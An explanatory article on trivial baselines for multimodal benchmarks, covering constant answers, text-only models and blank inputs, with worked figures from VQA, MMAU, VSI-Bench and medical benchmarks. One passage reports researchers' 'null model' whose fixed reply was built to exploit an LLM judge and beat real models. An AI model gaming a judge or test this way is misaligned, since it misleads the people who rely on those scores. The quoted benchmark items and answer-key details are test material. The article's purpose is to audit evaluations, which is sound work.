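# Constant-answer and text-only baselines as checks on multimodal benchmark results

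## What trivial baselines measure

A multimodal benchmark is a set of questions about images, videos or sound recordings, each with a known answer, that researchers use to measure how well an AI model can see or hear. A trivial baseline is a system that answers the same questions without access to the images, videos or recordings. It might pick options at random, answer "yes" every time, or use only the text of the question and its options. Its score shows how many of the benchmark's points a model could get without seeing or hearing anything.

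The design of modern models makes it easy for them to earn such points. They usually join an encoder, a neural network that turns an image or a recording into a sequence of numerical vectors, to a language model, which takes in those vectors with the words of the question and writes the answer. For example, MusiLingo, one of the audio models tested in *MMAU* (Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues, 2024), joins the music encoder MERT to the language model Vicuna. The language model, or text backbone, has normally learned from a great deal of text before anyone attaches an encoder to it. It can still answer questions without the encoder, and it keeps its language prior, the associations it has learned between wordings and answers.

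A benchmark item consists of an image or clip, a question, the correct answer and, usually, a short list of options. The wrong options are called distractors. MMAU has 10,000 such items on speech, music and environmental sounds, most of them with four options, and a 1,000-item subset called test-mini. People scored 82.23% on test-mini, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best audio model that Sakshi and colleagues tried, scored 54.90%. *AudioRSI*, an October 2026 paper on self-improving audio models, still uses test-mini as its primary evaluation.

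Accuracy, the share of items a model gets right, doesn't show how the model got them right. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg et al., 2026) points out that a high score doesn't distinguish a model that used the image from one that could answer from the question alone. The same problem arises with audio. Suppose a listening test has 100 items with four options each. One model gets 48 answers from the audio and guesses the other 52 at random, which adds 13 correct answers on average, for an expected score of 61. A second model works out 48 answers from the wording without using the audio and guesses the rest at random, so its expected score is also 61.

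### One item in full

One question in test-mini reads: "Based on the given audio, identify the source of the moo sound." The options are cow, sheep, goat and horse, and the correct answer is cow. In *MMAU mini*, a public copy of test-mini, the question is labeled "Reasoning", "Acoustic Source Inference" and medium difficulty.

A model can answer this item by recognising a cow's call in the clip or, without the clip, from the word "moo" in the text, which is the ordinary English word for that call. It scores the point either way. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the item as an example of a question that a language model can answer from text alone.

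The question's wording gives away the one fact a listener was supposed to get from the recording, which is what kind of sound it is. The clip comes from AudioSet, Google's collection of labelled recordings, whose entry for this label, *Moo*, defines the sound as the call of a cow or bull. The question seems to have been written from the label and the answer from its definition. The distractors are sheep, goats and horses, which don't moo, so "cow" would still be the sensible choice if the clip were replaced with silence or a barking dog.

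Several neighbouring items have the same defect. They ask for the source of "the hair dryer sound", "the sewing machine sound" and "the waterfall sound", and the answers are hair dryer, sewing machine and waterfall. But the same file also asks how many times a cow's moos occur in a recording, with 3, 4, 6 and 5 as the options. The answer is 5, and nothing in the text points to it. MMAU's difficulty labels rate this item easy and the original moo item medium, so they are no guide to whether an item requires listening. The wording can also mislead. The answer key gives "Mechanisms" as the source of a "ticking sound", although "Clock" is among the options. Reading the items therefore gives only a rough idea of how much a benchmark leaks, and measuring the leakage requires running a system that receives no audio.

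### Knowledge of the world and statistics of the test

A shortcut is a pattern that leads to the right answer without the ability the benchmark is meant to test. The moo shortcut relies on knowledge of the world, so it would work in any benchmark that asked the question, while other shortcuts work only in one test. *Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction for vision benchmarks.

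A model can use a knowledge shortcut to answer a question about the height of the refrigerator in a picture. Most refrigerators are about 150 to 180 centimetres tall, so a model that recalls the usual height will be close to the right answer without measuring anything in the image.

Some statistical shortcuts are visible in the answer keys. In the depth questions of CV-Bench, a vision benchmark, "keyboard" is the correct answer whenever a question asks about one. In VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos, more than half of the counting questions have an answer of three or fewer, and a system that always answers "2" scores well. The same benchmark asks in what order objects appear, and in all 50 correct answers that include a clock, the clock comes fourth, which can't be inferred from knowledge about clocks.

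The first 48 items in *MMAU mini* all ask about the source or identity of a sound, and the first option is correct in 39 of them. Always choosing the first option would score 81% on these items, compared with 25% for random guessing. Sakshi and colleagues shuffled the options five times for each question and took the model's most frequent choice as its answer, which removes this advantage. The advantage remains in any evaluation that keeps the options in their stored order.

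Some patterns in a benchmark's answers are hard to attribute to either the real world or the way the test was made. Brown and colleagues imagine a test that repeatedly asks whether the lamp or some other object is closer to the desk, and "lamp" is correct more often than it should be. Lamps may really tend to stand near desks, or the procedure that sampled the scenes may have happened to favour them.

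Knowing how tall refrigerators are is a real ability, so it is debatable whether using that knowledge counts as a shortcut. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) considered the same question for tests of reading in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. They allowed that background knowledge about the world may be a legitimate part of understanding language, but found learned irregularities in a dataset harder to defend. Brown and colleagues are stricter, and count any pattern that makes the image redundant as a shortcut, wherever it came from. Their definition seems right for a test of perception, because a vision score shouldn't include credit for knowing about refrigerators, even if a model may deserve that credit elsewhere.

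Where the problem comes from still matters in practice, because it determines which baseline will find it. Brown and colleagues compared models of different sizes from one family, LLaVA-OneVision, with and without visual input. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with pictures, using a larger language model raised scores more than adding images did. On VSI-Bench, a larger language model made almost no difference when the model had no video, as one would hope. But the examples of the clocks and the "2"s also come from VSI-Bench. Its designers had kept world knowledge out, yet patterns in the answer key still made answers guessable.

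### The ladder of baselines

Researchers therefore use several baselines, which form a ladder according to how much each may draw on:

1. A random guess uses only the list of options. Its expected score is the chance level, 25% when every question has four options.
2. A constant answer is the same for every question. The strongest version, the majority-answer baseline, gives whichever answer is most often correct.
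3. A constant answer per question type gives, for instance, "yes" to everything that begins "Is there" and "2" to everything that begins "How many".
4. An untrained text-only model reads the question and the options and answers from what it learned elsewhere. It can be the multimodal model itself, run without the image or sound, or its text backbone. "Untrained" means only that nobody has trained it on this benchmark.
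5. A text-only model trained on the benchmark's own text has seen many of its questions together with their correct answers, and can pick up regularities that exist nowhere else.

A baseline that gives one constant answer per question type can score much higher than one that gives the same answer to every question. Let P(a) be the share of questions whose correct answer is a. The best single answer scores max P(a). If the questions fall into types t, the best constant answer per type scores the sum over types of P(t) · max P(a | t), where P(t) is the share of questions of type t and P(a | t) is the share of those questions whose correct answer is a. This sum is never smaller than max P(a), because the baseline can use the same answer for every type. Suppose half the questions in a test begin "Is there", with "yes" correct for 90% of them, and half begin "How many", with "2" correct for 40%.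 Always answering "yes" scores 45%, while answering "yes" to the first type and "2" to the second scores 65%. A model that reads the whole question can divide the test even more finely, up to the limit where it knows the most likely answer to each exact wording.

Those are ceilings, and a real system can fall short of them. An untrained text-only model has no access to the answer key's frequencies, so it may score below a constant "2" even if it has broad world knowledge. Brown and colleagues also object that the untrained test shows when a model can answer without the image, but not why a particular question can be answered that way or how to fix it. They propose a trained version, which fine-tunes a language model on the text of most of the test, scores it on the rest, and repeats this with different splits until every item has been answered by a model that wasn't trained on it.

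Conversely, a text-only model can score well above chance on a benchmark where a constant answer does not. On MMAU's test-mini, Sakshi and colleagues report 26.00% for random guessing and 25.50% for the most frequent choice. Foo and colleagues gave the same questions to text backbones, and the best scored 50.8%.

### Where the ladder came from

The practice goes back to the start of visual question answering. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected about 760,000 open-ended questions on some 250,000 images. They asked the question writers to stump a "smart robot" with questions that need the image to answer. Ten people then answered each question, and a system earned full marks if at least three of them had given its answer. They reported results for their own model and a series of simpler baselines. The table gives accuracy in percent on photographs, without answer options.

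| System | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "yes" | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Most common answer per question type | 37.54 | 71.03 | 35.77 | 9.38 |
| Neural network, question only | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| Same network, question and image | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |
| People, question only | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |
| People, question and image | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |

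(They describe a random baseline as well, which picks from the 1,000 most common answers, but list no score for it. It would be well under 1%.)

The image added about seven points to the network's score, and most of that gain came from questions in the "other" category. On number questions, the full model with the image scored exactly one point higher than a baseline that gives one fixed answer per question type, so it was hardly counting. A network that received the image but no question scored 28.13%, slightly worse than always answering "yes".

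People who answered without seeing the image scored almost ten points below the 2015 question-only neural network, even though they know far more about the world. On yes/no questions they did worse than the constant "yes". The comparison is a little loose, since people and machines answered different portions of the test set, and people lose marks on open questions when their wording differs from the reference answers. Wording can't explain much of the yes/no result, though. More likely, the network had learned from training on the dataset how often each answer is correct, while the people had only common sense to go on. If so, a good part of the question-only score came from the statistics of the dataset. The paper also raises the possibility of "subtle statistical priors" about question types.

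*Ask Your Neurons* (2016) applied a similar series of baselines to DAQUAR, an earlier set of questions about images. One was a look-up table that returns the most frequent training answer to an identically worded question. *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines* (2016) reported that a simple model given only the question and a candidate answer was competitive on Visual7W, a multiple-choice benchmark.

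*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) then described what such models had been exploiting. In the VQA data, "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" is the right answer to 39% of those that begin "How many". For questions that begin "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading further scores 87%. Part of the cause is that the question writers were looking at the picture as they wrote, and people seldom ask whether a picture contains a clock tower unless they can see one.

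Goyal and colleagues also explain why balancing answers across the whole dataset would not be enough. Even if a test had as many "no" answers as "yes" answers overall, questions that begin "Is there a clock" could still have the answer "yes" 98% of the time, as they do in VQA. The answers have to vary for each individual question, so they paired each question, where they could, with two similar images that have different answers. On the original data, always giving the most common answer scored 27.38%, a question-only network scored 48.21%, and the best of the three full models they tested scored 60.36%.

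Researchers who work on text alone reached the same conclusion. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a premise sentence implies a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. Here the premise takes the place of the image, and the trivial baseline is a classifier given only the hypothesis. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained one on SNLI, a large dataset for this task, and it labelled 67.0% of the hypotheses correctly. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%.

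Gururangan and colleagues traced the clues to habits of the paid workers who wrote the sentences. One worker, asked to contradict a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, wrote that she is *not* taking money for them. Enough workers used negation this way for it to become a signal of contradiction. When asked for a hypothesis that might or might not be true, workers tended to add a purpose, such as the woman providing for her family. The clues also mattered for models that saw the premise. The strongest of the three tested scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, but 72.7% on the items that the premise-free classifier had got wrong.

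Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of check on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model beat the majority answer on six of them and did no better on the other four. On SNLI it scored 69.00%, against 34.28% for the majority answer. On one dataset it beat the best published result, 86.57% to 80.6%. SNLI's three labels are almost equally common, so a majority-answer baseline makes the dataset look sound. Poliak and colleagues argued that papers should report the hypothesis-only score as the stronger baseline.

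The problem persists in the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026. Brown and colleagues found non-visual shortcuts in all four of the vision and video benchmarks they examined, and Foo and colleagues found that audio models keep, on average, 60 to 72% of their score with no audio at all. The problem is avoidable, at least for some models. On Singla and colleagues' 2026 image benchmark, six open-weight models fell to between 1 and 9% without the image.

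## Choosing a constant-answer baseline

Constant-answer baselines are the easiest check on a benchmark, because anyone with the answer key can compute most of them without running a model. However, scores from different versions can be ten or more points apart on the same benchmark. For CV-Bench, Brown and colleagues give 33.3% as the chance level and 43.1% as the score of the majority answer. A model that scored 42% would look much better than guessing, but it would do worse than always giving the majority answer, which requires no images. The floor, or the score a result has to beat, is the highest score that a constant answer or a random guess can reach under the benchmark's own scoring rule.

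### Chance with unequal numbers of options

If the number of options varies, the chance level is the average of 1/k over all the questions, where k is a question's number of options. VSI-Bench's questions about direction (such as "If I stand by the refrigerator and face the sofa, is the kettle to my left or my right?") have two, three or four options, depending on the difficulty level. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang et al., 2025), which introduced VSI-Bench, reports a chance level of 36.1% for these questions. This matches (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 3, the average if each level has the same number of questions. Dividing one by the average number of options would give 33.3%, which is too low.

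Some questions in *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial prediction, have a set of options as their answer, and a response earns the point only if the whole set matches. The random baseline picks one of the eight valid sets, so its expected score on these questions is 12.5%. However, the reported baseline comes from a single random run, which is noisy on a small test. With 100 four-option questions, for example, a single run typically scores about four points above or below 25%. The expected score has no noise and takes one line of arithmetic to calculate.

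The baseline must also be averaged in the same way as the scores it is compared with. The overall score on *SpaceCast-Bench* is the mean accuracy across 16 task types, so a type with few questions counts as much as one with many. Human volunteers scored 87.2% by this measure, but they answered 86.5% of all questions correctly (3,340 of 3,862).

### The most common answer

*Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) shows that uniform guessing has the same expected score however often each answer is correct. The chance level therefore can't be used to measure how lopsided an answer key is, and a constant-answer baseline is needed.

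A benchmark with several question types needs a constant answer for each type. Yang and colleagues used the most frequent answer for each of VSI-Bench's eight tasks and called this the frequency baseline. The table compares it with the best score that any of their 15 models reached on the full benchmark, in percent.

| Task | Chance | Most frequent answer | Best of 15 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
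| Object count | none | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Absolute distance | none | 32.0 | 30.9 |
| Object size | none | 29.9 | 64.1 |
| Room size | none | 33.1 | 54.4 |
| Relative distance | 25.0 | 25.1 | 51.3 |
| Relative direction | 36.1 | 47.9 | 46.3 |
| Route plan | 28.3 | 28.4 | 36.0 |
| Appearance order | 25.0 | 25.2 | 48.6 |

On three of the eight tasks, no model beat the constant answer. Relative direction is the most instructive of these, because nine of the 15 models beat chance on it. According to the supplement to *Thinking in Space*, the designers spread the correct letters as evenly as they could, so the constant answer's 47.9% presumably comes from the wording of the answers, with some directions correct more often than others. Later models did better on the other two tasks. InternVL3-78B, added to the leaderboard on the *Thinking in Space* project page in April 2025, scores 71.2% on counting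 and 53.7% on absolute distance, but only 39.5% on relative direction.

The overall frequency baseline for VSI-Bench is usually given as 34.0%, but it comes to 35.5% when calculated the same way as the models' overall scores in the table, as an unweighted mean of the eight task scores. Perhaps the lower figure is an average over questions. The difference matters for a model near the baseline. LLaVA-Video-7B, with an overall score of 35.6%, beats the lower figure by 1.6 points and the higher one by 0.1.

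Differences in the constant-answer baseline between question types can reverse their apparent order of difficulty. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of computer-generated scenes in 34 domains, with five questions per image that were meant to get harder. The fourth question requires several steps of reasoning, and the fifth requires working out what would happen if the scene changed. All 16 models scored higher on the fifth question than on the fourth. But for the ten models run through an online service, the constant-answer baseline also rose, from 27.5% to 41.4%, and only three of the ten improved once the calculation allowed for it. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 37.7% to 47.4%, but its lead over the baseline shrank from 10.2 points to 6.0. Four of the ten models scored below the baseline on the supposedly easier question.

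Dividing the questions into too many types raises the floor artificially. Suppose a type contains only 20 questions with four possible answers, and the correct ones are assigned at random. The most common answer will be correct about seven times on average, so the floor for that type will be above 35% instead of 25%. With one question per type, the floor would be 100%. A system should be able to recognize each type from the wording, and each type should contain enough questions that luck adds little to the floor.

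### The most common letter

On a multiple-choice test, the constant answer can also be a letter. PMC-VQA is a benchmark of four-option questions about medical images. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (Ma, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each letter is correct among the benchmark's 2,000 test questions: A 21.9%, B 31.9%, C 30.5% and D 15.8%. The paper compares its models with a random baseline of 25%. InternVL2-2B scored 31.7% with the images, which is almost seven points above that baseline but slightly below the 31.9% that always answering "B" would have scored.

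Letter frequencies can also show how a model is choosing its answers. Without the images, InternVL2-2B and another small model, SmolVLM2-2.2B, both scored 21.9%, which is exactly the share of questions whose correct answer is A. Both models probably answered "A" every time. Ma and colleagues suggest that they fell back on the most frequent answer position, but A is only the third most frequent letter.

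Shuffling the options lowers the letter baseline to about chance. It doesn't remove favoured answers such as "keyboard" in CV-Bench, which stay correct wherever they appear in the list.

### Training answers or test answers

The majority answer can be taken from the training set or the test set. In PMC-VQA's training set, the most common answer letter is C, at 37.8%, so a baseline chosen from the training set always answers "C" and scores 30.5% on the test set. Choosing the most common letter in the test set instead gives "B", which scores 31.9%.

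The gap is small here, but the training majority is a prediction that someone could make before seeing the test, while the test majority is the best constant answer of its kind, chosen in hindsight. Jawaid and colleagues took their constant answer from the answer key. The published code for *MMLU-Reason* (2025), a multimodal reasoning benchmark, does the same by counting the correct letters in the questions it scores. The test majority is the only option for the many benchmarks that have no training set. It is also the better choice for a floor, since the aim is to find how many points one fixed answer could earn.

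The frequency baseline is hard to match for a model that has never seen the answer key. Without video, LLaVA-Video-7B scored 25.9% on VSI-Bench, below the frequency baseline of 34.0%, but that doesn't show that the benchmark is hard to guess.

Brown and colleagues describe that 25.9% as "above chance", although the only chance figure in their table is the 34.0%. VSI-Bench as a whole has no ordinary chance level, because half of its tasks have numeric answers instead of options. A results table on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, shows the same confusion. Its "Random Choice" row lists 34.00 for VSI-Bench, which a note identifies as the frequency figure, and 25.00 for another benchmark, MMSI. Anyone reporting a floor should say which kind it is and where the answers came from.

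The most common answer in a benchmark's training set is worth checking separately when a model has trained on that set, because the model can learn which answers are favoured. After fine-tuning on PMC-VQA, one of Ma and colleagues' models got 71.6% of the questions right when the correct answer was C and 31.1% when it was D. A larger model without this fine-tuning varied less, from 45.1% to 58.9% across the four letters.

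### Numeric questions

For a numeric question, the best constant depends on how the benchmark scores near misses. If only an exact match counts, the best constant is the most common value. If the score is the average absolute error, the best constant is the median, and if the score is the average squared error, the best constant is the mean.

VSI-Bench uses its own scoring rule, mean relative accuracy. An answer's relative error is its distance from the true value, divided by the true value. The answer gets a tenth of a point for each of ten limits (50%, 45%, 40% and so on down to 5%) that its relative error is below. If the true count is 3 and a model answers "2", the relative error is 33%, which is below the first four limits, so the answer gets 0.4 points. If the true count is 4, the error is exactly 50% and "2" gets no points.

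VSI-Bench leaves out objects that appear only once, so 2 is the smallest possible count. Always answering "2" earns full marks when there are two of the object and 0.4 when there are three. The 62.1% in the table probably comes from this answer, in which case part of the score is partial credit for near misses. According to the supplement to *Thinking in Space*, LongVILA-8B scored 47.5% on counting without the video because it often answered "2". With the video, it scored 29.1%.

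When a scoring rule gives partial credit based on relative error, the most common value isn't always the best constant. Suppose four of ten counting questions have the answer 2, three have the answer 4 and three have the answer 5. Always answering "2" earns 4 points. Always answering "4" earns 3 points for the exact matches and 0.6 for each of the 5s, where the relative error is 20%, for a total of 4.8. Under exact matching, "2" would score higher, 4 to 3. The safe method is to score every plausible value against the answer key with the benchmark's own code and keep the highest score.

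This matters more for quantities such as room size. Two rooms rarely have exactly the same area, so the most frequent value is close to arbitrary. A value from the densest part of the distribution could score higher. VSI-Bench's baseline scores of 33.1% for room size and 32.0% for absolute distance may therefore be lower than the best constant answers would achieve.

### How the metric changes the floor

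The choice of metric matters most for yes-or-no questions. If a share p of the correct answers on a test are "yes", a system that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of p. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, because it gets all the "yes" questions right and all the "no" questions wrong.

F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the system's "yes" answers that are correct and recall is the share of the true "yes" cases that it finds. A system that always answers "yes" has precision p, because a share p of the questions have "yes" as the correct answer. Its recall is 1, because it misses none of them. So F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

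| Share of "yes" answers | Accuracy of "always yes" | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 70% | 70.0% | 50.0% | 82.4% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 50.0% | 94.7% |

On a balanced test, answering "yes" to every question gives an F1 of 66.7%. Suppose a model gets 30 of 50 "yes" questions and 30 of 50 "no" questions right. It distinguishes the two to some degree, and its accuracy of 60% is ten points above the constant answer's, but its F1 is also 60%, almost seven points below the constant answer's. F1 also depends on which answer counts as positive. If that is "yes", then always answering "no" finds no positive cases and scores zero.

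Accuracy and F1 can move in opposite directions simply because a model becomes more likely to answer "yes". *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports a possible example. When 12 open-weight models reasoned before answering two-way questions about the symmetry of silhouettes, their average accuracy fell while their F1 rose. The paper calls this pattern consistent with a shifted decision boundary, though the fall in accuracy was small enough to be noise. Precision also rose, so a greater tendency to answer "yes" may not be the whole explanation.

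Plain accuracy doesn't show whether a model does better than a constant answer. For the medical benchmark *RadImageNet-VQA*, Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,000 CT and MRI images, 71.9% of which show an abnormality. One task is to say whether an image is abnormal. Always answering "abnormal" should score 71.9%, but 11 of the 12 models scored less. GPT-5 scored 27.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 17.8%, and Butsanets and colleagues suspect that these models tend to default to reporting no abnormality. That explanation fits GPT-5's score well, since always answering "normal" would score 28.1%.

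For questions about specific diseases, the same benchmark lists accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no". Averaging the two gives the balanced accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 78.1% of the "yes" questions right and 21.4% of the "no" questions, which averages to 49.8%. The 78.1% alone would overstate the model's skill.

Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of giving the same answer to every question, but a system can still score far above 50% by giving one constant answer per question type.

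### The best of many guessers

Researchers often try several prompts or settings and report the best result. The best of several random guessers scores above chance, so Yauney and Mimno propose using its score as the baseline.

If one guesser answers n questions, with probability p of getting each one right, its number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. Let F(k) be the probability that it gets at most k right. The best of t independent guessers gets at most k right only if all of them do, which has probability F(k)^t. The probability that the best one gets exactly k right is therefore F(k)^t − F(k−1)^t. The expected best accuracy is the sum of k times this probability over all values of k, divided by n.

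On 100 four-option questions, one random guesser scores 25% on average, while the best of ten scores about 32%. A score of 33% looks significant when compared with a single guesser, who does at least that well only about 4% of the time, but the best of ten does so about 37% of the time. On 100 two-option questions, the best of ten averages 57.5%. With 1,000 such questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best to average that score, so correcting for the number of guessers matters mainly on small tests.

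Yauney and Mimno applied this baseline to six language models on 16 text tasks with at most 200 questions each, choosing the best of up to 200 prompts. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those (22%) it didn't beat the best of equally many random guessers. When they reanalysed published results from other researchers who had tried only ten prompts per task, the share was between 3% and 6%.

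To use the formula, a reader has to know how many settings the researchers tried. Yauney and Mimno sampled 20 papers on prompting with examples, all from one 2023 conference. In three, the researchers said they reported the best of several prompts, and only one of these three papers gave the number of evaluations. If researchers choose the prompt on one set of questions and test it once on a fresh set, ordinary chance is the right comparison for the score on the fresh set.

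### Constant replies to open questions

When answers are free text, the floor set by constant answers depends on both the answer key and the scorer, which is often another language model. The only way to find the floor is to submit constant replies and see how they score.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant reply to every instruction, on three text benchmarks with GPT-4-1106-Preview as the judge. The null model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 86.5%, against 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. It also scored slightly above the best real model on Arena-Hard-Auto, with 83.0, and clearly above it on MT-Bench, with 9.55 out of 10.

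Zheng and colleagues designed the reply to exploit the judge, and replies that were merely persuasive won less than 1% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. An ordinary model wouldn't necessarily reach their score by accident, and the same reply might not work on a newer judge. Still, their result shows that a judge's agreement with human graders on normal answers is not enough to establish what a constant answer would score. Butsanets and colleagues, for example, found that their judge agreed with people 90.6% of the time on 380 responses, but those responses came from real models, so the check doesn't show what a fixed reply would earn.

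In radiology report generation, a model writes a report on a scan, and automatic metrics compare it with the radiologist's. Butsanets and colleagues note that the standard metrics correlate poorly with clinical correctness. A good constant answer would be a standard "normal" report, which says that the lungs are clear, the heart is of normal size and so on. Even a report on a sick patient often consists largely of such sentences. If the radiologist's report has six findings, five normal and one a suspicious nodule, a fixed report that calls all six normal matches five of them, or 83%, but misses the only one that needed attention.

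Anyone evaluating a report-writing model can measure this floor by scoring one normal report from the training data against every reference report in the test set. It helps to compute a separate score for patients with abnormal findings, since a high average may come mostly from the healthy patients.

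## Running a model without the image or audio

A constant answer ignores the wording of the question, so a text-only model is needed to measure how many points the wording is worth. Researchers who run one must decide which model to use, how to remove the image or audio, what to tell the model, and how to score its replies. They make these decisions differently, so two results labeled "text-only" may not be comparable.

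### Which model to run

The text-only baseline is usually the multimodal model under test, run without the image or audio. Comparing its scores with and without that input shows how much its result depends on the image or audio, which testing a different model can't show.

Running the text backbone instead shows what the language model could do before it was trained on images or audio. Foo and colleagues tested both the backbones and the full models without audio, and the two scores can be far apart. Two of their audio models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Audio-Flamingo-3, share a backbone that scored 45.5% on MMAU's test-mini. Without audio, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 48.7% and Audio-Flamingo-3 scored 60.9%. Because the models share a backbone, the 12-point difference between them probably comes from their later training, in which a model can also learn how people tend to word and answer questions about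 sound. The backbone's score alone would have understated Audio-Flamingo-3's score without audio by 15 points. For another model, DeSTA-2.5, the two scores were almost equal (28.4% and 28.1%).

The third choice, the strongest language model available, suits an audit of the benchmark rather than of one model. *Are You Really Listening?* (Zang, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 text-only models, with between 2 billion and 671 billion parameters, on MuChoMusic, a multiple-choice test about music. Eight scored above 50%, and the best reached 56.4%. Two of the eight were about the size of the audio models that people normally test on MuChoMusic, so a text-only model doesn't have to be very large to be informative.

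Relying on a single weak text-only model can be misleading. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested two text-only models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. MedGemma-27B-text, a medical model, scored 55.3%, and DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 40.7%. Always answering "no" would have scored 52.0%. If they had tested only DeepSeek-R1-7B, the questions would have looked impossible to guess from the text.

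A strong model may also have seen the benchmark's questions and answers during training, in which case its score includes some memorized answers. Those points don't come from perception either, but memorization calls for new questions, while rewriting the existing questions or options can fix wording that gives away the answer.

An evaluator who can do only two runs should use the model under test and a strong language model. A third run with the backbone is worth adding to see what the multimodal training changed.

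### Ways to remove the input

The simplest method is to send the question with no file attached. Foo and colleagues chose it to keep the effects of silent audio out of their scores. The drawback is that the language model gets no vectors from the encoder, which may never have happened during multimodal training. A blank image would still produce them. Some software also won't run a model without an image or audio file.

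Replacing an image with a blank one can give a very different result from leaving it out. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tests models that choose an action from a picture of a road. The small model SmolVLM chose the same action as before on 90% of frames when a gray rectangle replaced the picture, but on only 10% when the image was left out. The first result suggests that SmolVLM makes little use of the picture, while the second alone might suggest the opposite. The first is closer to the truth, since the model reacted to whether there was an image and very little to what was in it. The method made no difference for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which chose its original action on 39.6% of frames with a blank image, with noise and with no image.

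The color of a blank image seems to have little effect on whether a model answers at all. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 72.6% of questions with a black image, 73.2% with a white one, 73.6% with noise and 74.6% with a gray one. These differences are within the margin of error. The condition's label matters more to a reader, because a "text-only" condition may still include an image. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a benchmark of chest X-ray questions, uses that label for a condition in which the models received a uniform gray image.

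For audio, the corresponding choices are silence and noise. *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (2025) uses silence and notes that the MMAU paper and Zang et al. used random noise. *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* (2026) uses silence of the same length as the original recording, which keeps the shape of each question's input unchanged.

Another option is to attach a file from a different item, which is a natural input, so the model is unlikely to refuse or behave oddly because of its format. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79.2% of questions when it got a wrong image of the same general kind, more than with any of the blanks. Swapping files is a good test of whether answers follow the image, but a poor measure of how many points a model can get from the text alone. A model that sees well will describe the wrong image accurately and lose the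 point, even on a question it could have guessed from the text. It may also gain a point because the correct answer happens to be the same for both images.

### An encoder with random weights

The methods above change the input to a finished model. Researchers who train their own system can also disable its encoder before training. *ADIFF* (Deshmukh, Han and colleagues, 2025) did this for the task of describing in writing how two recordings differ. They set the audio encoder's weights at random, froze them, and trained the layers between the encoder and the language model as usual. The system could then learn the typical wording of such explanations, even though its encoder had never learned to recognize sounds.

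This baseline is useful when the answers are long texts, because a system can score well by imitating their style. Deshmukh and colleagues used two datasets, each with three levels of detail. Their main metric, SPIDEr, measures how closely a text matches a reference explanation. The table compares the random encoder with a trained one in the same system.

| Dataset and level of detail | Random encoder | Trained encoder | Random as a share of trained |
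| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AudioCaps, one sentence | 0.128 | 0.220 | 58% |
| AudioCaps, brief | 0.154 | 0.225 | 68% |
| AudioCaps, detailed | 0.107 | 0.123 | 87% |
| Clotho, one sentence | 0.127 | 0.212 | 60% |
| Clotho, brief | 0.589 | 0.641 | 92% |
| Clotho, detailed | 0.127 | 0.166 | 77% |

A system with a random, untrained audio encoder gets 92% of the 0.641 score for brief explanations on Clotho, which looks like the best result in the table. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that explanations at this level contain many stock phrases for contrasting two sounds, which are easy to learn. On each of two other metrics, the random encoder beat the trained one in one Clotho comparison.

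They describe the random-encoder score as the most a system can achieve without analyzing the audio. That is slightly too strong, because a random network still produces different vectors for different recordings, and the trained layers after it could learn to use some of those differences. Giving the system the same fixed vectors for every recording would prevent this. The method also requires training a second system, so anyone who only has access to a finished model can't use it.

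### Why silence and blank images can shift answers

A blank image contains information, namely that there is nothing to see. "No" is a reasonable answer if someone asks whether a completely black X-ray image shows a collapsed lung, or whether a dog barks in a silent recording.

Lotfinia and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They replaced every X-ray with the same noise image, then with the same photograph of a cat, and finally with nothing. Three of their multimodal models normally used the X-ray. With the noise or the cat, every answer these three gave to a question about whether a finding was present was "no". With no image, one of them, Qwen3-VL-32B, answered "yes" 30.5% of the time and kept 64.3% of its originally correct answers. None of the three kept more than 41.3% with the noise or the cat.

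The score of a model that always answers "no" depends on how many of the correct answers are "no". In one part of Lotfinia and colleagues' test, the finding is present in all 452 questions, so such a model scores zero. In another part, with 1,400 questions, it scores 53.6%. If a model answers "no" whenever it is given a noise image, a test with noise images could therefore make the first part look fully protected against guessing and the second look weak.

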